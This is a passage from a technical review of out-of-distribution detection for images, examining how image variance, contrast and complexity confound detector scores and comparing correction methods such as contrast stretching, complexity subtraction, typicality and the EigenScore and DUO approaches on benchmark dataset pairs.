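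The main danger of editing images is that it can change more than the intended property. Residual, which uses classifier features despite its name, lost more than 0.22 in AUROC whichever way the colour changed, so recolouring must have altered something else that this detector relied on. Excluding Residual, feature-based detectors lost an average of 4.1 points when charts turned black and gained 1.8 when they took on the colour of a lesion. A useful control would be to pass the charts through the same editing steps without changing their average colour, so that any change in AUROC would come from the editing.

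In another experiment, Anthony and colleagues added small squares of varying brightness to chest X-rays and tried to detect them with the Mahalanobis score. When the classifier had been trained on ordinary X-rays, in which the heart is bright, the AUROC was 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they trained classifiers on X-rays with the heart artificially darkened, the AUROC was instead 4.28% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. A fixed image statistic could not produce this reversal, because it does not depend on the training images. The same design would work for contrast, with one denoiser trained on normal images, another trained on low-contrast copies, and the contrast sweep run on both.

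None of these experiments isolates image variance. The recolouring preserves the variance within the chart but changes the variance of the whole photograph. If the chart covers a share $p$ of the image and its average brightness differs from the rest by $\delta$, that difference adds $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the image's variance. For a chart covering 5% of the image, the added variance is 0.0005 when $\delta$ is 0.1 and 0.0076 when $\delta$ is 0.4. The denoising detectors' small response to colour is therefore not evidence that they ignore contrast.

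### Comparing images of equal variance

A matched comparison avoids editing by comparing only ID and OOD images that already have similar variance. The following invented scores show how much this can change the result:

| Variance | ID scores | OOD scores | Pairs in which the OOD image scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| High | 8 | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 2 of 4 |

The usual pooled AUROC compares every OOD image with every ID image, regardless of variance class. The OOD image scoring 3 ranks above two ID images, those scoring 6 and 7 rank above four each, and those scoring 9 and 10 rank above all five. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

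Ranking the images by variance class alone, with high variance counting as OOD, again gives 20 of 25, or 0.80. The four high-variance OOD images rank above the four low-variance ID images in all 16 pairs. Eight pairs are ties and count as half each, which adds 4. The remaining pair, a low-variance OOD image and a high-variance ID image, is ranked in the wrong order and adds nothing.

Within each variance class, the score ranks half of the ID-OOD pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.50. The pooled AUROC of 0.80 comes from comparing low-variance ID images with high-variance OOD images. In this example, the score doesn't help separate ID from OOD images once the variance class is known.

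With more classes, a weighted average combines the results. If class $k$ contains $n_k$ ID images and $m_k$ OOD images and has an AUROC of $A_k$, then

$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_k n_k m_k A_k}{\sum_k n_k m_k}.$$

The classes need to be narrow, because variance can still differ between ID and OOD images within a broad class. If they are narrow enough, the same average computed with variance itself as the score should be close to 0.5.

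*MIRTO* compared brightness on FLAIR scans with REFLECT, one of the reconstruction models, and which one scored higher depended on how the pixels were grouped. When *MIRTO* computed an AUROC for each patient and averaged the results, FLAIR brightness scored 0.018 higher. When it pooled the pixels of all patients, FLAIR brightness scored 0.071 lower. This is probably because FLAIR brightness ranks pixels well within a brain, but its scale is not comparable between brains.

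Matching can discard many images. Suppose each test set has 10,000 images, with 8,000 low-variance images in the ID set, 2,000 in the OOD set, and the rest high-variance. Pairing each ID image with an OOD image from the same variance group leaves 2,000 pairs in each group, or 4,000 images per set. The remaining images may also be unusual, such as the lowest-variance CIFAR-10 photographs and the highest-variance SVHN digits, and the matched AUROC describes only these images. If the two ranges of variance do not overlap, no matched comparison is possible, and the evaluator needs different test sets or edited images.

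In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) trained a variational autoencoder on T2 brain scans from 653 healthy people and used scans from another source, BraTS, as OOD. In one version of the experiment, they adjusted every brain's brightness histogram to match that of a reference brain. This equalizes the scans' mean and variance, and everything else that depends only on how often each brightness occurs.

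The AUROCs of reconstruction error on slices without a lesion were:

| OOD scans | Original brightness | Matched histograms |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS, T2 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BraTS, T1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

For T2 scans, matching made almost no difference, so overall contrast cannot explain why the error separates the two sources. As a check, Heer and colleagues compared healthy slices from the training source with each other, and the AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

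These results are the best evidence from a matched comparison that reconstruction error can measure something beyond variance, but several explanations remain possible. Scanners differ in sharpness and noise, which affect fine detail without necessarily changing the histogram. The BraTS slices also come from patients with tumours, which may distort parts of the brain outside the marked lesion. Heer and colleagues matched whole brains, so individual slices could still differ in variance.

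### Matching the spectrum

Images with the same variance can still differ in smoothness. A Fourier transform makes it possible to control for this by splitting an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The amplitudes determine the power spectrum, while the phases determine where the waves line up to form edges and objects.

Scrambling the phases removes the objects and keeps the spectrum:

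1. Compute the Fourier transform of the image.
2. Compute the Fourier transform of an image of random noise, and add its phases to those of the original. Using noise keeps the result a real image.
3. Leave the amplitudes and the average brightness unchanged, and transform back.
4. For a colour image, add the same random phases to all three channels, which preserves the correlations between colours.
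5. Check the variance and spectrum again, because clipping pixels outside the valid range changes both.

The scrambled image looks like a cloudy texture. A related edit gives an image the amplitudes of another image but keeps its own phases, so that its main shapes usually remain recognisable. Together, the two edits allow three comparisons:

| Treated as ID | Treated as OOD | What the AUROC measures |
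|---|---|---|
| ID images | The same images, scrambled | Whether the score responds to anything besides the spectrum |
| Scrambled ID images | Scrambled OOD images | How well the spectrum alone separates the two datasets |
| ID images with amplitudes from other ID images | OOD images with amplitudes from ID images | What remains when spectra match but shapes stay visible |

For a linear denoiser that applies one filter across the whole image, the expected error depends only on the amplitudes and the average brightness. An image and its scrambled copy therefore have the same expected error, and the AUROC in the first row is 0.5. A trained network will probably give a higher AUROC, because scrambling destroys the flat regions and clean edges that make photographs easy to denoise.

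A high AUROC in the first row is therefore weak evidence of detecting unfamiliar content. The scrambled images also compress badly, so they differ from the originals in complexity even though their spectrum is the same. One way to check is to repeat the comparison with a denoiser trained on a different dataset. If it separates the images from their scrambled copies equally well, the score favors edges and smooth areas in general, regardless of what the training images showed.

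The second row is easier to interpret. If the original datasets give an AUROC of 0.95 and their scrambled versions give 0.94, the spectrum is enough to produce the result. If the scrambled versions give 0.55, the original result probably depends on how the content of each image is arranged. But a network may respond to scrambled images differently from photographs, since neither scrambled dataset resembles its training data.

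The third row comes closest to testing whether a detector recognises unfamiliar content. Exchanging amplitudes can leave faint ripples around edges, and a detector could succeed by finding them, so the evaluator should edit the ID images as well. The evaluator can then group the edited images by compressed size, as with variance, to check whether complexity explains the detector's remaining success.

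Flipping an image, as Graham and colleagues did with faces, is a simpler test of the same kind and usually preserves file size as well. When Heer and colleagues turned the BraTS scans upside down, the AUROC for detecting slices with lesions fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Mirroring the scans left to right lowered it only to 0.73. The autoencoder had evidently learned the normal orientation of a brain, so an upside-down healthy brain probably has a large error too, which makes lesions harder to pick out.

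### When variance is part of the shift

A drop in AUROC after matching does not always mean the score is faulty. If a new scanner produces scans with lower contrast, the lower contrast causes part of the change in score. Matching the contrast then removes a real effect of the shift along with the confound.

Brightness may be a useful signal in the T1 scans from Heer and colleagues. T1 and T2 are different scanner settings, and the same tissue can be bright in one and dark in the other. Matching the histograms lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.88. A hospital that wants to catch scans made with the wrong setting has no reason to prefer the AUROC after matching, because the difference in brightness is part of what it wants to detect. The 0.88 is more relevant for a detector that should find only unfamiliar anatomy.

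Before testing, the evaluator should therefore state whether a change in contrast counts as a reason to flag an image, and then report both the original and the matched AUROC.

### Reporting uncertainty

Matched comparisons use fewer images than ordinary ones, so uncertainty matters more when interpreting them. In the invented example, the AUROC within variance classes uses only eight pairs. If the score carried no information, this AUROC would vary across samples with a standard deviation of 0.25. A value of 0.50 from so few pairs is therefore compatible with either a useful or a useless detector.

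For a matched set with $n$ ID and $n$ OOD images, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about $1/\sqrt{6n}$. With 50 images of each kind, the standard error is 0.058. Estimating the AUROC to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 1,600 of each. A finding of no difference after matching is meaningful only if the confidence interval excludes differences that would matter.

A bootstrap gives intervals for more complicated comparisons, such as the difference in AUROC between the model's score and the variance baseline. Each repetition draws images at random with replacement from each test set, until the new sets are as large as the originals, and computes both AUROCs on the same draw. The middle 95% of the differences from a thousand repetitions forms the interval. Using the same images for both detectors makes the comparison more precise than two separate intervals. If several images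 come from one patient, the bootstrap draws patients instead of images, because slices of the same brain are not independent. For a comparison within variance classes, it draws separately within each class.

Retraining a network can also change the result, and a bootstrap over images does not capture this. Anthony and colleagues trained 25 classifiers and found a highly significant difference between red and green ink with the Mahalanobis score, but they report that the dataset contains only 22 usable images of each colour. For an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error from sampling 22 OOD images is about 0.06, several times the interval of roughly 0.01 that they report across classifiers. Their test shows that the difference holds across retrained classifiers on these images, but new photographs with red ink could give a different result. The colour chart comparison uses about 950 images with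 lesion-like colours and 1,190 with other colours, so image sampling error affects it much less.

Choices made during the analysis are another source of error. Anthony and colleagues chose the best setting of each detector separately for each kind of artefact, and they show that the colour effect does not appear at some layers of the network. The number of variance classes, the range of the contrast sweep and the choice of compressor can also affect the result. An evaluator should fix these choices in advance or report the results for all reasonable ones.

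## Correcting scores for variance and complexity

If a score depends on image variance, an evaluator can change the images before scoring them, adjust the score afterwards, or add a second signal. Each correction assumes something about how variance affects the score. If that assumption is wrong, the correction can reverse the dependence instead of removing it.

### Contrast stretching and perfect reconstruction

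*Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues, 2022) measured how brightness and contrast bias the likelihood of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's decoder outputs a probability distribution for each pixel, and the likelihood depends on how much probability these distributions give to the actual pixel values. On uniform images, the likelihood followed a U-shaped curve, high for black and white and low for mid-grey.

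The direction of the contrast bias depended on the decoder's distribution. High-contrast images had a higher likelihood when the decoder modeled brightness as a continuous number between 0 and 1, and a lower one when it gave each of the 256 brightness levels its own probability. A correction that always shifted the scores of high-contrast images in the same direction would therefore help one of these models and harm the other.

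Their first remedy subtracts the score that the image would get if the decoder reproduced it perfectly:

$$\log p_{\text{corrected}}(x)=\log p(x)-\log p(x\mid \hat x=x).$$

With a Bernoulli decoder, the simplest choice, a pixel $x$ with reconstruction $\hat x$ contributes $x\log\hat x+(1-x)\log(1-\hat x)$ to the log-likelihood. With perfect reconstruction, this is 0 for a black or white pixel but −0.69 for a mid-grey one. A uniform mid-grey image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore has a log-likelihood about 710 lower than a black one, even if the decoder reproduces both exactly. Subtracting the log-likelihood of a perfect reconstruction removes this difference, leaving a term that is 0 for any exact copy and negative otherwise.

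Subtracting the score for a perfect reconstruction leaves a kind of reconstruction error, so the correction removes only the bias that comes from the pixel distribution. With Gaussian pixels of fixed variance, the perfect score is the same for every image, and subtracting it does not change how the images rank. The method therefore cannot correct a denoiser's squared error, which corresponds to this case.

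The second remedy, contrast stretching, changes the images themselves. If $a$ is the 5th percentile of an image's pixel values and $r$ is the distance from there to the 95th percentile, each pixel becomes

$$x'=\min\!\left(\max\!\left(0,\frac{x-a}{r}\right),1\right).$$

Stretching multiplies the contrast of an image whose percentiles are 0.4 and 0.6 by five. Copies of a photograph that differ only in contrast and brightness become identical, apart from clipping and rounding, so any score computed afterwards stays constant in a contrast sweep. Stretching also magnifies sensor noise in faint images and is undefined for uniform ones, where $r=0$. Stretched images can still differ in variance, because their pixels can be distributed differently between the same two percentiles.

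Chauhan and colleagues trained VAEs on nine datasets and combined the two remedies. With clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as ID and MNIST digits as OOD, the original likelihood tended to be higher for the digits, but the corrected likelihood separated the two sets perfectly. With CelebA as ID, the AUROCs on four other photographic datasets rose from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. Stretching was essential for photographs, and it helped even when the VAE was trained on unstretched images. Varying brightness and contrast during training did not help.

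The appendix to *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* also tests whitening, which equalises the variance of an image's colour channels and removes the correlation between them. After whitening, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.85, but one trained on SVHN reached only 0.39 against CIFAR-10 and 0.05 against traffic-camera pictures of cars. Normalising the variance can thus leave a severe inversion, or move it to the same pair of datasets with their roles exchanged.

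The combined remedies failed with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, with AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.66 on everything except noise. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's variety, because a VAE has to learn where things usually appear in an image. Training on a single CIFAR-10 class raised the average AUROC by 0.06 to 0.20. In three other datasets, shifting, flipping or rotating ID images lowered their corrected likelihood. The method should therefore suit images with a fixed layout, such as medical scans, better than general photographs.

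### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trace the unreliable likelihoods to image complexity and offset it directly. Their score is

$$S(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}-L(x),$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines $L(x)$ as the size of the compressed image in bits per dimension. A compressor acts like a model of images in general, since it gives short codes to the images it treats as probable. The score is therefore a likelihood ratio between a general model and the trained one, and it has no parameters to fit.

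As noted earlier, the average energy of a set of images is the sum of entropy and mismatch. A compressor's average file size is the same entropy plus an inefficiency, the extra bits it uses compared with the best possible code. Subtracting file size from energy cancels the entropy and leaves the mismatch minus the inefficiency. If the model has learned the ID density exactly, ID images have no mismatch, so OOD images score higher on average whenever their mismatch exceeds the compressor's inefficiency on OOD images minus its inefficiency on ID images.

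The correction works as intended for independent Gaussian pixels and an ideal compressor. The values in the table are in natural-log units per pixel and omit constants that are the same for every image.

| Contrast relative to ID | Energy | Compressed size | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.125 | −0.693 | 0.818 |
| Same | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Double | 2.000 | 0.693 | 1.307 |

Energy alone is lowest for low-contrast images, which makes them appear most normal, while the corrected score is lowest at the usual contrast of the training data. Real compressors are far from ideal, especially on tiny images, where fixed parts of the file make up much of its size. With the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images had an energy 1.075 bits per dimension lower than CIFAR-10 test images. To restore the correct order, compressed SVHN files would have to be about 413 bytes smaller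 on average than compressed CIFAR-10 files.

Serrà and colleagues report that their correction performs comparably to or better than existing detectors across many datasets, models and compressors. Chauhan and colleagues got more uneven results with VAEs. The correction did well on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but poorly on SVHN against CIFAR-10, and it made random noise much harder to detect. Noise hardly compresses, so the method subtracts the most from the scores of images that the likelihood alone would flag. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that "over-correction" explains some of the high AUROCs on well-known hard pairs.

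The evidence on complexity correction conflicts for diffusion models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that complexity strongly affects the parts of the likelihood that come from mild noise, and reports that its complexity-corrected ratio matches the state of the art. Javid and colleagues compared methods on twelve dataset pairs, where the complexity-corrected likelihood averaged 0.576, slightly below 0.584 for the uncorrected likelihood. *EigenScore* contains the same values to three decimals, so the two comparisons are not independent evidence.

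That comparison is a weak test of the correction because the uncorrected likelihood doesn't show the inversion that the correction should repair. The uncorrected AUROC is 0.545 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, whereas Heng and colleagues obtained 0.091 with a diffusion model on the same pair. The correction also changed each AUROC by at most 0.020, although SVHN's plain images should compress much better than CIFAR-10's. Compressed size must have had little influence on the ranking, perhaps because the likelihoods varied much more than the file sizes or because the two were on different scales.

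### Dividing by a background model

A likelihood ratio can also use a second trained network in place of the compressor. In a method from 2019 by Ren and colleagues, which Chauhan and colleagues describe and test, the second model learns from ID images with random corruptions. The corruptions should destroy the objects but leave the statistics of the background. The score is

$$S(x)=\log p_{\text{background}}(x)-\log p(x),$$

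and it assumes that whatever both models have learned is irrelevant to detection.

In the Gaussian case, this does not remove the dependence on contrast. Suppose the corruption acts like added noise of variance $t$. A direction with ID variance $L$ then has the weight

$$\frac{1}{2L}-\frac{1}{2(L+t)}=\frac{t}{2L(L+t)},$$

which is still positive, so low-contrast images still look more normal. With $t=0.1$, the weight of a coarse direction with $L=1$ falls from 0.5 to 0.045, but that of a fine direction with $L=0.0001$ only falls from 5,000 to 4,995. The ratio discards coarse structure and keeps the sensitivity to fine detail. The VAE results fit this pattern: the ratio did extremely well with SVHN as ID and CelebA as OOD, and failed with the roles exchanged.

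Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) observe that many earlier corrections fail when the generative model is a VAE. Their alternative, likelihood regret, measures how much the likelihood improves when the encoder is retrained on the single test image. An ID image should gain little, because the encoder already handles it well. The retraining makes the score 50 to 100 times slower to compute than the perfect-reconstruction correction. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2023) notes that many recent corrections need a lot of computation or do not generalise well to complex natural images.

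### Dividing by the feature norm

Reconstruction error in a classifier's features has its own version of the variance problem. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, project an image's feature vector $h$ onto the few directions in which ID features vary most. The error is the length of the part that the projection $\hat h$ loses. If $\mu$ is the average ID feature vector and $\theta$ the angle between $h-\mu$ and its projection, then

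$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert=\lVert h-\mu\rVert\sin\theta .$$

OOD features tend to have larger angles, as one would hope, but they also tend to lie closer to the mean. Suppose an ID vector has length 20 and $\sin\theta=0.5$, while an OOD vector has length 15 and $\sin\theta=0.67$. Both errors are about 10. Guan and colleagues found this kind of overlap on all four of their OOD sets for ImageNet and divided the error by the feature norm:

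$$r(x)=\frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

They concede that $r$ alone still separates the sets weakly. Dividing by the norm discards a useful signal, since unfamiliar images often have a low norm. Their final score restores this signal by multiplying $1-r$ by the negative logit energy, and they report state-of-the-art results when they combine $r$ with a strong energy-based detector.

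The same division would fail on the pixels of a denoiser. In the single-pixel example, dividing the average reconstruction error by the image variance gives:

| Image variance | Error | Error divided by variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3125 | 1.25 |
| 1 (ID) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.3125 |

The new score ranks images in exactly the reverse order, flagging faint ones and accepting those with high contrast. It would therefore show a large improvement on a benchmark made of smooth OOD sets, even though it still measures only variance.

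### Scores that flag both extremes

An unusually low energy can itself be a warning. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, distinguish the region where the density is highest from the typical set, where almost all samples fall. In the earlier Gaussian example, the uniform grey image has energy 0, while ID energies cluster around 1,536. A typicality score measures the distance from the cluster:

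$$S(x)=\bigl|E(x)-\bar E_{\text{ID}}\bigr|.$$

The grey image now has an extreme typicality score. On OOD images with 10% less variance, the typicality score has an AUROC of 0.996, compared with about 0.002 for the plain energy.

Typicality fails when different properties of an image offset each other in the energy. Suppose OOD images have 10% less variance than ID images in 2,972 fine directions and about four times as much in the remaining 100 coarse ones. The two changes cancel, so the average energy stays at 1,536 and the AUROC is about 0.54. Typicality misses any OOD image with an ordinary energy. Such misses are much easier with photographs than with Gaussian noise, since Guth and colleagues found an enormous range of energies among ordinary ImageNet pictures.

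Testing a batch of images together makes the method more sensitive. If OOD and ID energies differ by half a standard deviation on average, a single image is weak evidence, but the mean of 25 images differs by 2.5 standard errors. However, all the images in the batch must come from the same source, which can't be assumed when images are screened one at a time. Chauhan and colleagues note that the test performs relatively poorly on single images.

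Density-of-states estimation, by Morningstar and colleagues, uses several statistics $T_j$ instead of one. It fits a smoothed histogram $q_j$ to each statistic on the training images and flags images with rare values:

$$S(x)=-\sum_j\log q_j\bigl(T_j(x)\bigr).$$

The version in *EigenScore* uses three statistics from a Glow model: the log-likelihood, the log-density of the code, and the volume term. The method misses an OOD image if all three values are common among ID images. It checks only these statistics, but an evaluator could add variance or file size.

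The twelve-pair comparison includes both two-sided scores, computed with Glow, and the likelihoods computed with diffusion models.

| ID | OOD | Likelihood | Complexity-corrected | Typicality | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.676 | 0.630 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.615 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.753 | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.552 | 0.558 | 0.504 |
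| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.714 | 0.752 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.599 | 0.583 | 0.469 | 0.456 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.460 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.481 | 0.469 | 0.648 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.484 | 0.466 | 0.464 | 0.520 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.957 | 0.911 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.961 | 0.904 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.994 | 0.956 |
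| **Average** | | **0.584** | **0.576** | **0.701** | **0.693** |

The two-sided scores work best when SVHN is the ID dataset, whose images are similar to one another and have a narrow range of energies. They also avoid the usual inversion when CIFAR-10 is ID and SVHN is OOD. They are close to chance between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whichever is ID, and the low-level statistics of these two datasets hardly differ. WAIC, which uses the mean and variance of the likelihoods from five Glow models, averages 0.698.

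DiffPath is also two-sided. Heng and colleagues fit a density to ID values because their theory predicts that two datasets will have different values, but not which will be higher. A two-sided score can still be inverted if OOD values lie closer to the centre of the ID range than most ID values do. This may be why DiffPath scores only 0.328 on SVHN against CelebA.

### EigenScore: the uncertainty of the denoiser

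Another approach is to look for a signal that does not measure the size of an error at all. When a denoiser receives a noisy image, many clean images could have produced it. *EigenScore* measures how widely these candidates spread, using an identity for the best possible denoiser $f$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x\mid y)=b^2\,\frac{\partial f(y)}{\partial y}.$$

The covariance matrix of the candidates equals the noise variance $b^2$ times the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input $y$. Its three largest eigenvalues are the variances along the three most uncertain directions. The score sums these eigenvalues at each noise level, standardises each sum and adds the results.

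The paper's theoretical argument has a gap. The paper proves that an ID denoiser restores OOD images worse than a denoiser trained on those images would. It then concludes that the ID denoiser's error must be larger on OOD images than on ID images. This does not follow, because the OOD images may be easier to denoise.

A better argument comes from the two-sheet example, where the denoiser is most uncertain about the OOD images halfway between the ID sheets because either sheet could be the source. Javid and colleagues prove that, in this example, total uncertainty is higher on average for OOD images than for ID images at every noise level.

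*EigenScore* reports an average AUROC of 0.869, with noise levels and averaging rules tuned separately for each pair of datasets on validation images that include OOD ones. With one fixed setting, the average is 0.834. On CIFAR-100 against CelebA, the tuning raises the AUROC from 0.448 to 0.700. Javid and colleagues obtained an average of 0.838.

### DUO: adding feature sensitivity to reconstruction error

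DUO also measures sensitivity, but in an intermediate layer of the denoiser, before later layers can suppress the response. It works as follows:

1. Add mild noise to the test image, giving $y$.
2. Draw 32 random directions $v_j$ of length 1. Move $y$ by a small step $\delta=0.1$ forwards and backwards along each, and record the response of the layer's features $\phi$:
$$r_j=\frac{\phi(y+\delta v_j)-\phi(y-\delta v_j)}{2\delta}.$$
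3. Compute the covariance matrix of the responses (without subtracting their mean) and add up its three largest eigenvalues. The sum is large if the features react strongly along a few directions.
4. Repeat at three noise levels, standardise each result on 500 held-out ID images and average them, giving more weight to the more stable levels.
5. Standardise this sensitivity and the plain reconstruction error on the same ID images, giving $z_J$ and $z_R$, and combine them as $S=\gamma z_R+(1-\gamma)z_J$.

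DUO chooses its settings without OOD images. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best distinguishes ID images from rotated or upside-down copies. It uses the same copies to set the weight $\gamma$ of reconstruction error, which ranges from 0.21 for CIFAR-10 to 0.51 for CelebA. DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore.

| ID | OOD | Sensitivity alone | DUO | EigenScore |
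|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.661 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
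| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.861 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.866 | 0.994 | 0.982 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.900 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| **Average** | | **0.856** | **0.897** | **0.838** |

Most of DUO's success comes from sensitivity, since reconstruction error alone averages 0.704. Adding reconstruction error helps most when SVHN is the in-distribution dataset, but it hurts detection on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the error is strongly inverted.

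On CIFAR-100 against CelebA, DUO's AUROC of 0.544 is worse than the 0.697 from reconstruction error alone. Sensitivity looked like the stronger signal for this model on the rotated copies, so DUO gave it about two-thirds of the weight, but it did not help detect faces. A diagnostic variant that uses OOD images to choose the layer and noise levels raises the AUROC to 0.769, but those images come from CelebA, the dataset it is tested on.

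### Does feature sensitivity depend on variance?

Javid and colleagues varied the spread of synthetic OOD samples. Reconstruction error was inverted for compact samples, while uncertainty stayed above chance throughout. However, that experiment used the exact covariance of a known distribution, not the features of a trained network. They do not report a correlation between sensitivity and variance or a contrast sweep on real images.

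Theory does not settle whether output sensitivity depends on contrast. For Gaussian data, the best denoiser multiplies every input by the same matrix, so its output sensitivity is the same for all images, whatever their contrast, and cannot detect out-of-distribution ones. Trained denoisers adapt to the image, and in the ideal case described earlier, a pattern of squared strength $x_k^2$ has a shrinkage factor of $x_k^2/(x_k^2+b^2)$. With $b^2=1$, halving the contrast of a pattern with squared strength 4 lowers this factor from 0.8 to 0.5, so output sensitivity should rise with contrast. Normalisation layers can have the opposite effect on a network's features. They divide by the spread of the activations, so the same small step can cause a larger response in a faint image.

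The step that selects DUO's layer provides indirect evidence because it compares images with rotated or flipped copies, which have the same variance. At the chosen layer, sensitivity separated the copies from the originals with an average AUROC of 0.87 for CIFAR-10, 0.82 for CelebA, 0.73 for CIFAR-100 and 0.69 for SVHN. These values are slightly optimistic because each comes from the best of many layers, but variance cannot explain them.

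The benchmark results also show that sensitivity responds to more than variance. Sensitivity alone reaches an AUROC of 0.861 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where a simple measure of smoothness is near chance. Its AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN add up to 1.849 over the two directions, compared with 1.141 for reconstruction error. It is unknown how much of the 0.988 on SVHN would remain at equal contrast, but a contrast sweep with the published code could measure this.

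### Choosing a correction

The first check on any correction is to rerun the dataset pair in both directions, with each dataset used once as the ID set. If the AUROC rises in one direction and falls by a similar amount in the other, the correction has reversed the dependence on a simple property. The second check is to repeat the contrast sweep on ID images. After a successful correction, the score either stays flat as contrast changes or is lowest near the usual contrast of the training data.

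The right correction depends on what the detector has to catch. Contrast stretching removes the effect of lens fog almost perfectly, so no score computed afterwards can detect the fog. A two-sided score computed on the unstretched image still can.

Contrast stretching suits a detector that should ignore the fog, as long as the training images are stretched in the same way, and feature sensitivity is the most promising signal to add. If the operator needs to know about both kinds of change, two detectors with separate thresholds are safer than one combined score, in which ordinary contrast could offset unfamiliar content. The operator can also tell from separate alarms whether to clean the lens or look at the picture.
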